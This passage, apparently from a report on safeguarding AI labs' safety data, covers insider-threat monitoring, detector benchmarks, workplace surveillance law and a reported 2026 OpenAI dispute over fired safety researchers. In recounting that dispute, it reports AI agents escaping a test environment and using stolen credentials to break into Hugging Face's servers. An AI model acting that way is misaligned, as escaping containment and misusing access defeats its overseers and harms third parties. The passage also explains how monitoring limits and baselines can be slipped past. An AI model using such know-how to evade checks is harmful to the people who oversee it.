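Later work weakens that second result. Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the dates and places of the policies. With those corrections, the original survey still showed a similar fall, but a much larger survey showed no clear effect. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that people with convictions became more likely to get government jobs, with no sign of harm to young Black men. Rose (2021) studied Seattle's law in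 *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* and found almost no effect on the people the law was meant to help.

The callback experiment is the hardest of these to dismiss, because the applications were identical except for the details Agan and Starr varied. But it measured callbacks for entry-level jobs, and a lab choosing between researchers can also consider their publications and references. The result may apply better to contractors who hire hundreds of chat reviewers quickly from short forms. California requires employers to keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin separately from the hiring files. A lab could use this data to check whether some groups drop out before anyone has seen a criminal record, and ask its contractors to do the same.

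### What makes employers accept a record

Delaying the criminal-record question doesn't address employers' reasons for asking it. *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record* (Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman, 2023) tested ways to address those reasons. The researchers used a national staffing platform to ask hiring managers at nearly a thousand American businesses whether they would accept workers with records under various conditions. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because their answers affected which workers the platform could send them.

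Initially, 39% of businesses would accept workers with criminal records. The share rose above half when the platform offered insurance against theft and damage, provided one good review of the worker's past performance, or ran a check showing no convictions in the past year. Wage subsidies could achieve similar gains but cost much more. The platform later loosened its background-check rule and began offering the insurance.

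Insurance would do little for a lab, because money can't make a leaked conversation private again. The performance review is easier to adapt. Someone with an old but relevant conviction could start with chats that have identifying details removed, then move to identifiable ones after six months of good work. If new reviewers without a record started the same way, no one would be singled out, and an undetected impostor could read less.

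## Monitoring staff who have access

A researcher can pass every check, hold access for a good reason and still misuse it. A lab will find out only if it records what people do with its safety data and someone reviews the records.

### What a lab can record

The most useful record is the data store's own log, which should show who searched, the words they typed, the records they opened, the case or task they gave as a reason, and anything they exported for every access. Search terms can reveal a purpose that a list of files would not. For example, someone who searches for a former partner's e-mail address is probably not working on a case.

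Work laptops can record uploads, copying to USB sticks and newly installed programs, and door readers can record who entered a room and when. These logs are most useful together. Linwei Ding's badge scans at Google looked normal until investigators realised he had been in China on the same dates.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI's and Anthropic's job adverts for investigators mention three kinds of monitoring software. SIEM tools gather logs from across the company, DLP tools look for sensitive data leaving the company, and UEBA tools flag people whose behaviour suddenly changes. Anthropic also expects its investigators to use its model, Claude, to work faster.

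AI lets a company search far more of what its staff write. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report that OpenAI's security team gives published leaks to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and e-mails. ChatGPT then lists the files or channels that contained the information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone. Nearly everyone on such a list will be innocent, because it includes everyone who had access to the information.

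xAI alleges that Xuechen Li deleted system logs to hide his copying, so a lab should also protect its logs by immediately sending a copy of each entry to a separate system that the monitored staff cannot change.

### Rules, baselines and random checks

The simplest way to use a log is to write fixed rules. An analyst picks something that honest work rarely requires, such as opening 200 conversations in a day, searching for a colleague's name or uploading a transcript to a personal account. The software alerts a reviewer whenever somebody does it. Staff can understand such rules, and the lab can test them. But anyone who learns that the limit is 200 can open 199 conversations a day, or nearly 1,000 in a working week, without triggering an alert.

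A lab can also plant a few invented conversations, perhaps from a fictional celebrity, and have the software report anyone who opens one. Honest staff have almost no reason to open them, so false alarms are rare.

Software that detects unusual behaviour compares people's activity with a baseline instead of a fixed limit. It might count the records an investigator opens each day for 60 working days, then calculate the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 8, a day with 70 records is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. A system set to flag anything above 3 would raise an alert, and a reviewer would check for an innocent explanation, such as a large new case.

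Comparing employees' activity with their own usual levels can catch copying that stays below a fixed limit, but a patient employee can shift the baseline. Someone who opens 2% more records each week will double their daily count in about eight months without any sudden change.

In random review, software picks a sample of accesses each day, whether or not they look suspicious, and a reviewer checks whether the employee's stated reason for each one matches the case file. The reviewer can often do this without opening the user's conversation, which avoids a further loss of privacy. If the reason doesn't match, the reviewer asks the employee about it.

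If the software picks 2% of accesses for review, a single improper lookup has only a 2% chance of being picked. Over 48 weeks, somebody who snoops once a week has about a 62% chance of having at least one lookup picked. If reviewers recognise only half of the improper lookups they examine, the chance of catching that person falls to about 38%. Staying under a limit doesn't help the snooper, because they can't know which lookups the software will pick.

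| Misuse | Fixed rules | Detection of unusual behaviour | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snooping | Good if each lookup must match a case | Weak, because one extra lookup looks normal | Good against repeated snooping |
| Bulk copying | Best, because the software can block the copying at once | Good for amounts below the limit | Too slow |
| Slow leakage | Weak, unless the rule counts totals over months | Weak, because the baseline adjusts | Best of the three, if the stated reasons are false |

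Slow leakage is the hardest to catch. If an investigator normally opens 200 records a week, opening five more each week for a journalist or a spy would add only 2.5%, but that would come to 240 records over 48 weeks. The lab would have a better chance of noticing if it compared the number of records each person opens with the number of cases they close over several months.

If the job requires someone to read the material they leak, every stated reason will be true and random review will find nothing wrong.

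### A hundred alerts a day

Monitoring software can raise more alerts than a lab has staff to review. If 500 people each open 40 records a day, the software checks 20,000 accesses. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it raises 100 false alerts a day.

If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, 100 alerts a day take about 33 hours of reviewers' time. One person who spends six hours a day on alerts can check 18, so the lab needs six reviewers, or seven to cover holidays and illness. If the software also flags one real case of misuse a week, the reviewers have to find it among about 500 false alerts.

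The burden on honest staff is just as large. With 100 alerts a day among 500 people, each employee triggers one about every five working days on average. Employees will soon stop taking reviewers' questions seriously, and reviewers will expect every explanation to be innocent.

Giving fewer people access proportionally reduces the work of checking alerts. If only 30 people can open the records, their 1,200 accesses a day trigger 6 false alerts, which take two hours to check. Even if those 30 take over some of their colleagues' work and open 100 records each, they trigger 15 false alerts a day. To get down to 6 a day without restricting access, the lab would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.03%.

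Narrower access also makes it practical to randomly review a larger share of accesses. At three minutes each, checking 2% of 20,000 daily accesses takes 20 hours, while checking 10% of 1,200 takes six. If someone makes one improper lookup a week for 48 weeks, raising the share from 2% to 10% increases the chance of catching them from 38% to about 91%, assuming reviewers miss half of the improper lookups they examine.

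### Why reported accuracy is misleading

Companies rarely share real logs of their employees' behaviour, so most researchers test detection software on simulated ones. The most widely used come from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group that also collects real insider cases. One popular version covers 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million actions, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal actions by 70 of those employees.

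High accuracy on this data can be nearly meaningless because misuse is rare. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) describes a model trained only on normal behaviour to flag departures from it. The model reached 96.61% accuracy on a combination of CERT versions. On the full log of 32.8 million actions, software that never raised an alert would be right 99.98% of the time.

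The proportion of insiders is also unrealistic. In CERT's simulated company, 7% of employees are insiders, compared with 0.1% (5 in 5,000) in the earlier lab example. If a detector flagged 95% of guilty people and 1% of innocent ones, about 88% of the people it flagged at CERT's company would be guilty, compared with about 9% at the lab.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) makes only 1% of its synthetic log entries threats, to be more realistic. That rate is still very high for a lab, since 20,000 accesses a day would include 200 acts of misuse.

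Invented behaviour can also be too simple. In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated the realism of log entries from 1 to 5. Entries from CERT averaged 1.78, partly because its e-mails are mostly meaningless strings of words. Logs from a competition between teams of university students averaged 4.25, and logs that Yu and colleagues generated by having AI agents play the staff of three small organisations averaged 4.20.

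They then tested four detectors on F1, a score that combines the share of misuse a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The four averaged about 0.93 on CERT and about 0.76 when trained and tested on the new logs. (The study's abstract gives higher averages than its detailed results.) When trained on CERT and tested on the new logs, three of the four labelled everything an attack, and the fourth's score fell from 0.955 to about 0.47.

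Yu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own data was harder, and their data is also synthetic. A lab would also train a detector on its own logs, which should work better than using one trained at another company. But the result gives a lab good reason to ignore a vendor's CERT score and ask for a trial on its own records, with a count of false alerts per day.

### What language models add

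Language models can read chat messages, file records and login histories together, which older software does poorly. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. All ten caught both of the hostile insiders they had to find, but their false-positive rates varied widely. In a period before any misuse began, most models wrongly flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees (about 2.1%), while the worst flagged 39 (81.3%).

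Even at the lower rate of 2.1%, the models would flag about 105 innocent staff in a lab of 5,000. The test included only two hostile insiders, which is too few to estimate how often the models would miss one. Newer models than those Flynt tested may flag fewer innocent staff and miss fewer hostile insiders.

One of the simulated insiders, Jax, phoned a colleague named Chris to trick him, and somebody logged in to Chris's account 17 minutes later. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still flagged Chris as suspicious. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared him because the login came from an unfamiliar device while his normal sessions continued on his own phone. A lab should check for these signs before accusing anyone, because a log of an account's activity doesn't record who was using it.

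Flynt also shows why short time windows fail. Jax copied files to a folder on one day, compressed them on another and moved them to cloud storage on a third. A system that examines a few days at a time, and needs two warning signs before it alerts anyone, can miss all three steps. The models reconstructed the copying once they received Jax's full history. The two-sign rule also missed a careless employee who had left a password in code, because that mistake was the only sign. A lab therefore needs separate rules for careless exposure, and a history long enough to connect actions weeks apart.

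A high score from a monitoring model may reflect who somebody is as well as what they did. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied models that were trained to predict the text of ordinary workdays in CERT's logs and that give high scores to days they predict badly. Part of the score came from errors in predicting details such as the person's place in the organisation and simulated personality. When Angdembay scored only behaviour, the chance that an insider's day of misuse ranked above one of their own normal days rose from about 68% to 85%.

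The usual test hides this problem, because more than 99% of its comparisons are between different people. At a real lab, someone with an unusual job, or the only member of a team abroad, could get high scores even when behaving normally. It is fairer to score only behaviour and compare each person with their own past behaviour and with others in the same role.

Explanations of a flag can be unreliable too. Researchers look inside the model for patterns that are more active on days of misuse and offer them as the reason for the score. Angdembay found that removing these patterns made the model's predictions worse, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. In 33 of 34 runs, a fairly small change to one technical choice in the test removed more than half of the measured effect or reversed it. An employee questioned about a flag should therefore see the log entries themselves, not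 just the software's explanation for the flag.

### How monitoring changes people

Monitoring can prevent misconduct as well as detect it. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to catch theft by waiters. One common trick was to take cash for a drink and then delete the sale. Each week the software sent managers a list of the most blatant cases. The order in which restaurants got the software depended mainly on the installation team's travel schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with similar ones still waiting.

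Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, either because waiters worked harder for tips or because the software also deterred theft that it couldn't identify. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently. Waiters who had stolen before were more likely to leave, but managers seem to have dismissed few of them.

Other research found the opposite effect. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor more where people already break rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance.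 Those employees cheated more, felt less responsible for their own behaviour and put more of the responsibility on whoever was watching. The effect was weaker when the researchers treated people respectfully and paid them as promised.

The average effects of monitoring across many studies are small. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. In their published version, which pooled 94 samples, they found no evidence that monitoring in general improves performance. They also found that monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took, although workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

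Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and found similar results. Monitoring was weakly correlated with higher stress (0.11), lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and more behaviour that harms the employer (0.09), and had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01). It accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The researchers think laboratory experiments probably understate the effects in real jobs.

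The difference in what each employer monitored helps reconcile these findings. The restaurant software looked for one type of dishonest act, reported only cases that a waiter could hardly defend, and gave the evidence to a manager who could respond. The participants in the cheating experiment knew only that someone was watching them. Most of the pooled studies covered ordinary work, where monitoring may cause stress without preventing anything. Thiel and colleagues make a similar distinction and accept that targeted monitoring can deter theft.

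How employers treat staff also matters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment with 768 call-centre workers who earned bonuses for persuading people to pledge donations. Managers phoned some donors to check the pledges, and when the researchers made those checks seem less thorough than they were, cheating rose. But Nagin and colleagues (2002), who ran the study, found that many workers didn't cheat more, and linked the difference to how well workers thought the company treated them.

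None of this research involved AI researchers or spies. Like the hospital's trial of warning e-mails, it supports using open, specific monitoring against snoopers and opportunistic thieves much more strongly than against professionals.

### What American law allows

The federal Wiretap Act bars companies from intercepting calls, messages and conversations unless an exception applies, such as one party's consent. Employers usually get consent through a written policy. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a lab there could not hide microphones in its meeting rooms to catch a leaker.

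Under the federal Stored Communications Act, a company may generally read messages on an e-mail system it provides, but not messages in its employees' private accounts. In 2008 a federal court in New York ruled that a fitness company had broken the law by opening a former employee's private e-mail with a password saved on a work computer. California bars employers from asking for passwords to personal social media accounts.

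The National Labor Relations Act protects most employees who are not supervisors when they discuss pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on these discussions or give the impression of doing so. In 2025 the labour board's acting general counsel withdrew a 2022 memo that had proposed tighter limits on electronic monitoring, but the ban on spying remains. A lab that set its software to flag chat messages about a union or a joint complaint over working hours would risk violating that ban.

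Since May 2022, New York has required any private employer with a place of business in the state to tell new employees in writing if it monitors their phone calls, e-mail or internet use. The employer must also obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Penalties are $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. These sums are trivial for a large lab, and the law doesn't limit how much an employer may monitor.

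California's rules are more demanding. Since January 2023, its main consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of larger businesses. A lab must tell them what personal information it collects and why, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Employees can ask for a copy of their information and correct errors, but can't make the lab delete records it needs for security. From January 2027, further rules apply if software makes decisions such as dismissals without meaningful human involvement.

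California's constitution also protects privacy at private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a children's home hid a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night, and the two women who worked there by day sued. The state's supreme court agreed that the camera had intruded on their privacy, but rejected their claim because the director had a serious reason, had used the camera only outside their working hours and had never recorded them. A lab that installs a camera after finding a recording device, as OpenAI did, has a stronger defense if it also limits where and when the camera records.

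### The Bărbulescu judgment

Courts applying European law consider more directly whether an employer could have monitored less. Bogdan Bărbulescu was in charge of sales at a Romanian company, which had asked him to open a chat account to answer customers. In July 2007 the company monitored the account for about a week and confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included intimate messages to his brother and his fiancée. It then dismissed him for personal use of the account.

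In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee's privacy. The employee knew that his company banned private use of its computers, but not that it would read his messages. National courts must now consider whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how much it monitored and for how long, what reason it had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, how it used the results, and what safeguards protected the employee. An employer needs a stronger reason to read messages than to record when they were sent.

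The European Court of Human Rights allows some secret monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket hid cameras above its tills for ten days after losing large amounts of stock. The court found no violation, because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft and had limited the filming to a small public area. A lab in Europe could use that reasoning to justify a brief, targeted investigation, but not permanent secret surveillance of its whole staff. It would also have to comply with data protection law and, in some countries, negotiate with staff representatives first. In Germany, an elected works council must agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff.

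### Watching the data instead of the person

The evidence and the law both support monitoring the data store closely and not monitoring employees' private lives. The store's log can show specific acts that innocent people rarely commit. Monitoring the store also avoids most of the intrusion that causes resentment, and is the easiest kind of monitoring to defend as necessary.

| Source | What to record | What to leave out |
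|---|---|---|
| Data store | Every search, opening and export, with the stated reason | Nothing |
| Work laptop | Uploads and copies, with file name, size and destination | Keystrokes, webcam images and regular screenshots |
| Secure rooms | Entries, exits and devices found there | Conversations |
| Work chat and e-mail | Safety data sent to the wrong place | Mood, opinions and contacts with colleagues |
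| Private life | Nothing | Personal accounts and devices, social media, location |

Labs should keep upload logs for at least two years, because Google found some of Ding's uploads more than a year and a half after he made them. A record of file names and destinations is enough to start an investigation, and reveals much less about an employee than the contents of every message would.

Software that looks for changes of mood is especially likely to flag the wrong people, and a lab that scans its chat for resentment would mostly flag its critics. In Flynt's simulation, a disgruntled employee named Tasha wrote passive-aggressive messages, read other departments' files and worked odd hours. A safety researcher who thinks the lab is ignoring a danger might do all three. Jax, who was actually stealing data, wrote deliberately neutral messages, and two of the models that noticed Tasha's tone missed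 his.

The lab should tell staff its monitoring rules, including what it records, who can read the logs and how long it keeps them. According to one survey that Thiel and colleagues cite, explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%. The lab can keep the exact limits secret, so that a thief doesn't know how much they can take without exceeding them.

Anyone who can read the logs could use them to track a colleague or find out who has been talking to a board member. The lab should also log the reviewers' searches and have somebody outside the security team check a random sample. Executives need the same monitoring as everyone else. Huxiu quotes a former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, who says 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a foreign power getting close to their executives.

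### The case for watching more

A lab that monitors only its data store can miss a professional spy. Ahmad Abouammo accessed only a few Twitter accounts, and the strongest evidence against him was in his relative's bank account. The recorder at OpenAI would have captured executives' conversations without anyone touching a database. Security officials can reasonably argue that a lab facing foreign intelligence services needs to notice debts, secret payments and suspicious friendships before any information leaves the lab.

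One security chief quoted by Huxiu recommends checking candidates' finances, social lives and social media, giving some of them polygraph tests, and checking employees' finances regularly after they join. Constantin reports that OpenAI already screens off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need prior approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

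But these cases don't show that monitoring employees' private lives would have worked, because the employers had no access to Abouammo's foreign payments or the OpenAI engineer's alleged chatbot questions. Wider monitoring would also collect far more information about the thousands of employees who are not spies, including their illnesses, relationships and politics. A foreign agency that stole those files could use them to decide whom to approach and how.

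A lab can monitor the small group with access to the most dangerous findings more closely without surveilling them at home. It can inspect their work laptops without warning and compare door records with login locations. It can tell people about these checks before they join the group, so that anyone who objects can choose other work. Scheduled re-checks can cover finances where the law allows.

Outside warnings can also justify closer monitoring of one person for a limited time. If the FBI tells a lab that a foreign official is cultivating one of its engineers, the lab could review when that engineer has accessed safety data and check any new access daily for a month. Someone outside the security team should approve the decision in writing, with an end date, and confirm that the warning concerns espionage and not a complaint the engineer has made.

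## Investigating suspected misuse without silencing whistleblowers

After monitoring software raises an alert, the lab still has to find out what happened, and the suspect may be one of the employees most likely to report a danger. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, and people still dispute how it responded.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate a serious accident that the company revealed in July. Some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.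 Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI's investigation of the three safety researchers reportedly began with a leak to the press. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, described a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, says the security team suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their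 personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some had messaged Greenblatt there, reportedly with automatic deletion turned on.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in. The company had therefore authorised some contact with Redwood, but not necessarily contact with Greenblatt or any discussion of model designs.

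In its first statement, OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The word "beyond" suggests that this work was part of the case against them. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

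In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him, without putting anything in writing, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that he had never shared company secrets, and the letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The letter also warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

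Wang says the accusation against her was different, and that OpenAI told her it had fired her for opening an executive's e-mail. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), she says OpenAI had delegated access to the mailbox to her for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. According to Wang, she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

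### What OpenAI has not disclosed

By the end of October, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three shared, who received it or which policies they broke. It is also unclear whether each was dismissed over the suspected leak of model designs, since Wang reports a different reason from the other two. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either account.

In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, the letter also says that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives replied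 that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, OpenAI has already had one serious accident after hearing a relevant warning from its staff, and it needs staff to keep giving such warnings.

The researchers' letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of the four organisations in its new assessment programme.

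Both sides could be partly right. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but having to share some information does not mean being allowed to share all of it. Balesni may have removed everything he thought was sensitive but still left in something his employer wanted to protect.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence that someone leaked. Suppose 200 people knew about a leaked design and one of them leaked it. Suppose half of leakers would have disappearing chats with an outside researcher, but so would a tenth of innocent staff, because they value privacy or because their contact chose the setting. About 20 innocent people would then have such chats. Finding one on someone's phone would raise the chance that they were the leaker from 0.5% to about 2.5%, which is enough to justify more questions but far too little to justify dismissal.

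### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the exit agreements

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive material before sharing the document. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

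He also said that he had earlier told board members in a memo that the company's security was inadequate. By his account, OpenAI told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of only warning him. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

In both disputes, a safety researcher consulted outsiders and lost his job, though he says he had taken out the sensitive parts. Aschenbrenner could name the document and the disputed line, so outsiders could judge how serious the disclosure was, but Korbak and Balesni say they received no such details. A lab could prevent many of these disputes by naming someone who must answer within a day when a researcher asks whether a document may go to a particular outsider.

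In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise.

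That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The same problem can arise in misuse investigations, which often end in a negotiated departure. A lab that offers a suspect money to leave quietly may be buying a witness's silence, so any such agreement should state plainly that the person can still report dangers to the authorities.

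### Which reports the law protects

American employers can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so a dismissal can be unfair and still lawful. Whistleblower laws make an exception for people dismissed over a protected disclosure. Each law protects only disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the whistleblower law most relevant to safety researchers' work. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in the same protected group who has the power to investigate or correct it.

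The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

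Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Labs therefore have a strong reason to keep good records as events happen, because they would struggle to prove this without them.

A report that colleagues are reading users' chats for fun would fall far below SB 53's threshold. California's general whistleblower law may cover such a report, because it protects any employee who reasonably believes their employer is breaking a law and reports this to a government agency or to someone inside the company who can deal with it.

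The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees and contractors immunity from trade-secret lawsuits and prosecution if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing them, and it does not excuse someone who obtained the secret by breaking into a system.

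An SEC rule bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies too. It would help an employee who believed that a lab had misled investors about a danger, but not one whose only concern was the danger itself. At companies with publicly traded shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The act's protections should now apply at Anthropic, which listed in November.

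The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Congress does not appear to have passed it, since House members were still asking Altman for a voluntary promise in late October 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

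| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues |
| California's general law | A suspected breach of any law | Government agencies, and people in the company who can act |
| Trade-secret immunity | A suspected breach of any law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence |
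| SEC rule | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, weak security | Regulators, Congress and people in the company who can act |

None of these laws lists journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. An employee who gives an evaluator evidence without permission is therefore mostly unprotected, even if the evaluator would understand the danger better than any regulator. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures that reach an official indirectly. It might therefore apply if the evaluator passed the evidence to an official in confidence, but an employee would be unwise to rely on that.

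An employee whose lab has told them to work with an evaluator, however, breaks no rule by sharing what the lab has agreed to share. Korbak's case may depend on the limits of his instructions, which is one more reason to put evaluators' access terms in writing. Internal warnings can also have protection that conversations with outsiders lack. The researchers' letter says Balesni coordinated with board members and executives. If he warned any of them about a catastrophic danger and that contributed to his dismissal, SB 53 could apply regardless of what he said to outsiders.

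A lab can close much of this gap itself by promising in its contracts not to punish employees who, in good faith, take a safety concern to an evaluator the lab has already approved. The promise would cover only reports that leave out users' identities and working instructions for causing harm.

### A procedure for investigating

Before alerting anyone, the investigator should copy the relevant logs, stop automatic deletion, and collect records that might clear the suspect as well as those that might incriminate them. For example, a message in which a manager approved the disclosure is as important as the record of the file being sent.

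Investigators should decide separately whether to request messages from an employee's personal phone. California limits employers' requests for employees' personal accounts and text messages, but allows requests that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The investigator should ask for messages with a particular person between particular dates, not for the unlocked phone, which may also contain messages to a lawyer or a regulator. Refusing to hand over a phone should not count as evidence of guilt.

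The lab should suspend the person's access to the data in question on the day of the first interview. It should keep paying them, and confirm in writing that the suspension is a precaution and will end after, say, ten working days unless an independent reviewer extends it. Someone suspected of misusing one data store can often keep working on something else. If they have to stay at home, they need a way to ask for documents that support their defence.

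The lab then puts the allegation in writing, with enough detail for an innocent employee to disprove it. For example, it could write, "On 4 September you sent this document to this person, our policy required approval, and we can find none." A general accusation such as "You broke our trust" is impossible to answer. If the document is too sensitive to attach, the employee can read it in a secure room.

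The employee should have at least five working days to reply, with help from a lawyer or colleague, and should be able to name witnesses. If they say they were reporting a danger, a lawyer outside the security team should handle that claim and decide whether the law protects the report. The security team does not need to know which regulator the employee spoke to.

Someone outside the employee's management line should make the decision. That person should not be the investigator, whoever made the complaint or an executive whose decisions the employee has criticised. If the dispute involves the chief executive, an independent board member or an outside employment lawyer could decide it.

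The sanction should depend on what the person intended and how much harm they caused or risked.

| | Little harm or risk | Serious harm or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Fix the process and remind the employee of the rule | Retrain the employee and limit access for a time |
| Knowingly ignored a rule, without meaning harm | Written warning | Loss of access, and possibly dismissal |
| Snooping, personal gain or intent to harm | Usually dismissal | Dismissal, and legal action if justified |

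A lab should not punish anyone for a protected disclosure, or increase the penalty for something else because the person complained earlier. Aschenbrenner says his security memo had that effect. The decision-maker should compare the case with previous ones. If half the team sent evaluators similar documents without approval and nobody objected, the lab needs a very good reason to dismiss only the person who had been criticising it.

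Finally, the decision-maker records the findings, the evidence, the rule broken and the reason for the sanction, and gives the employee a copy. Writing a short decision may take a day, but it allows a proper appeal and gives the lab a record to show a court.

### The mailbox dispute

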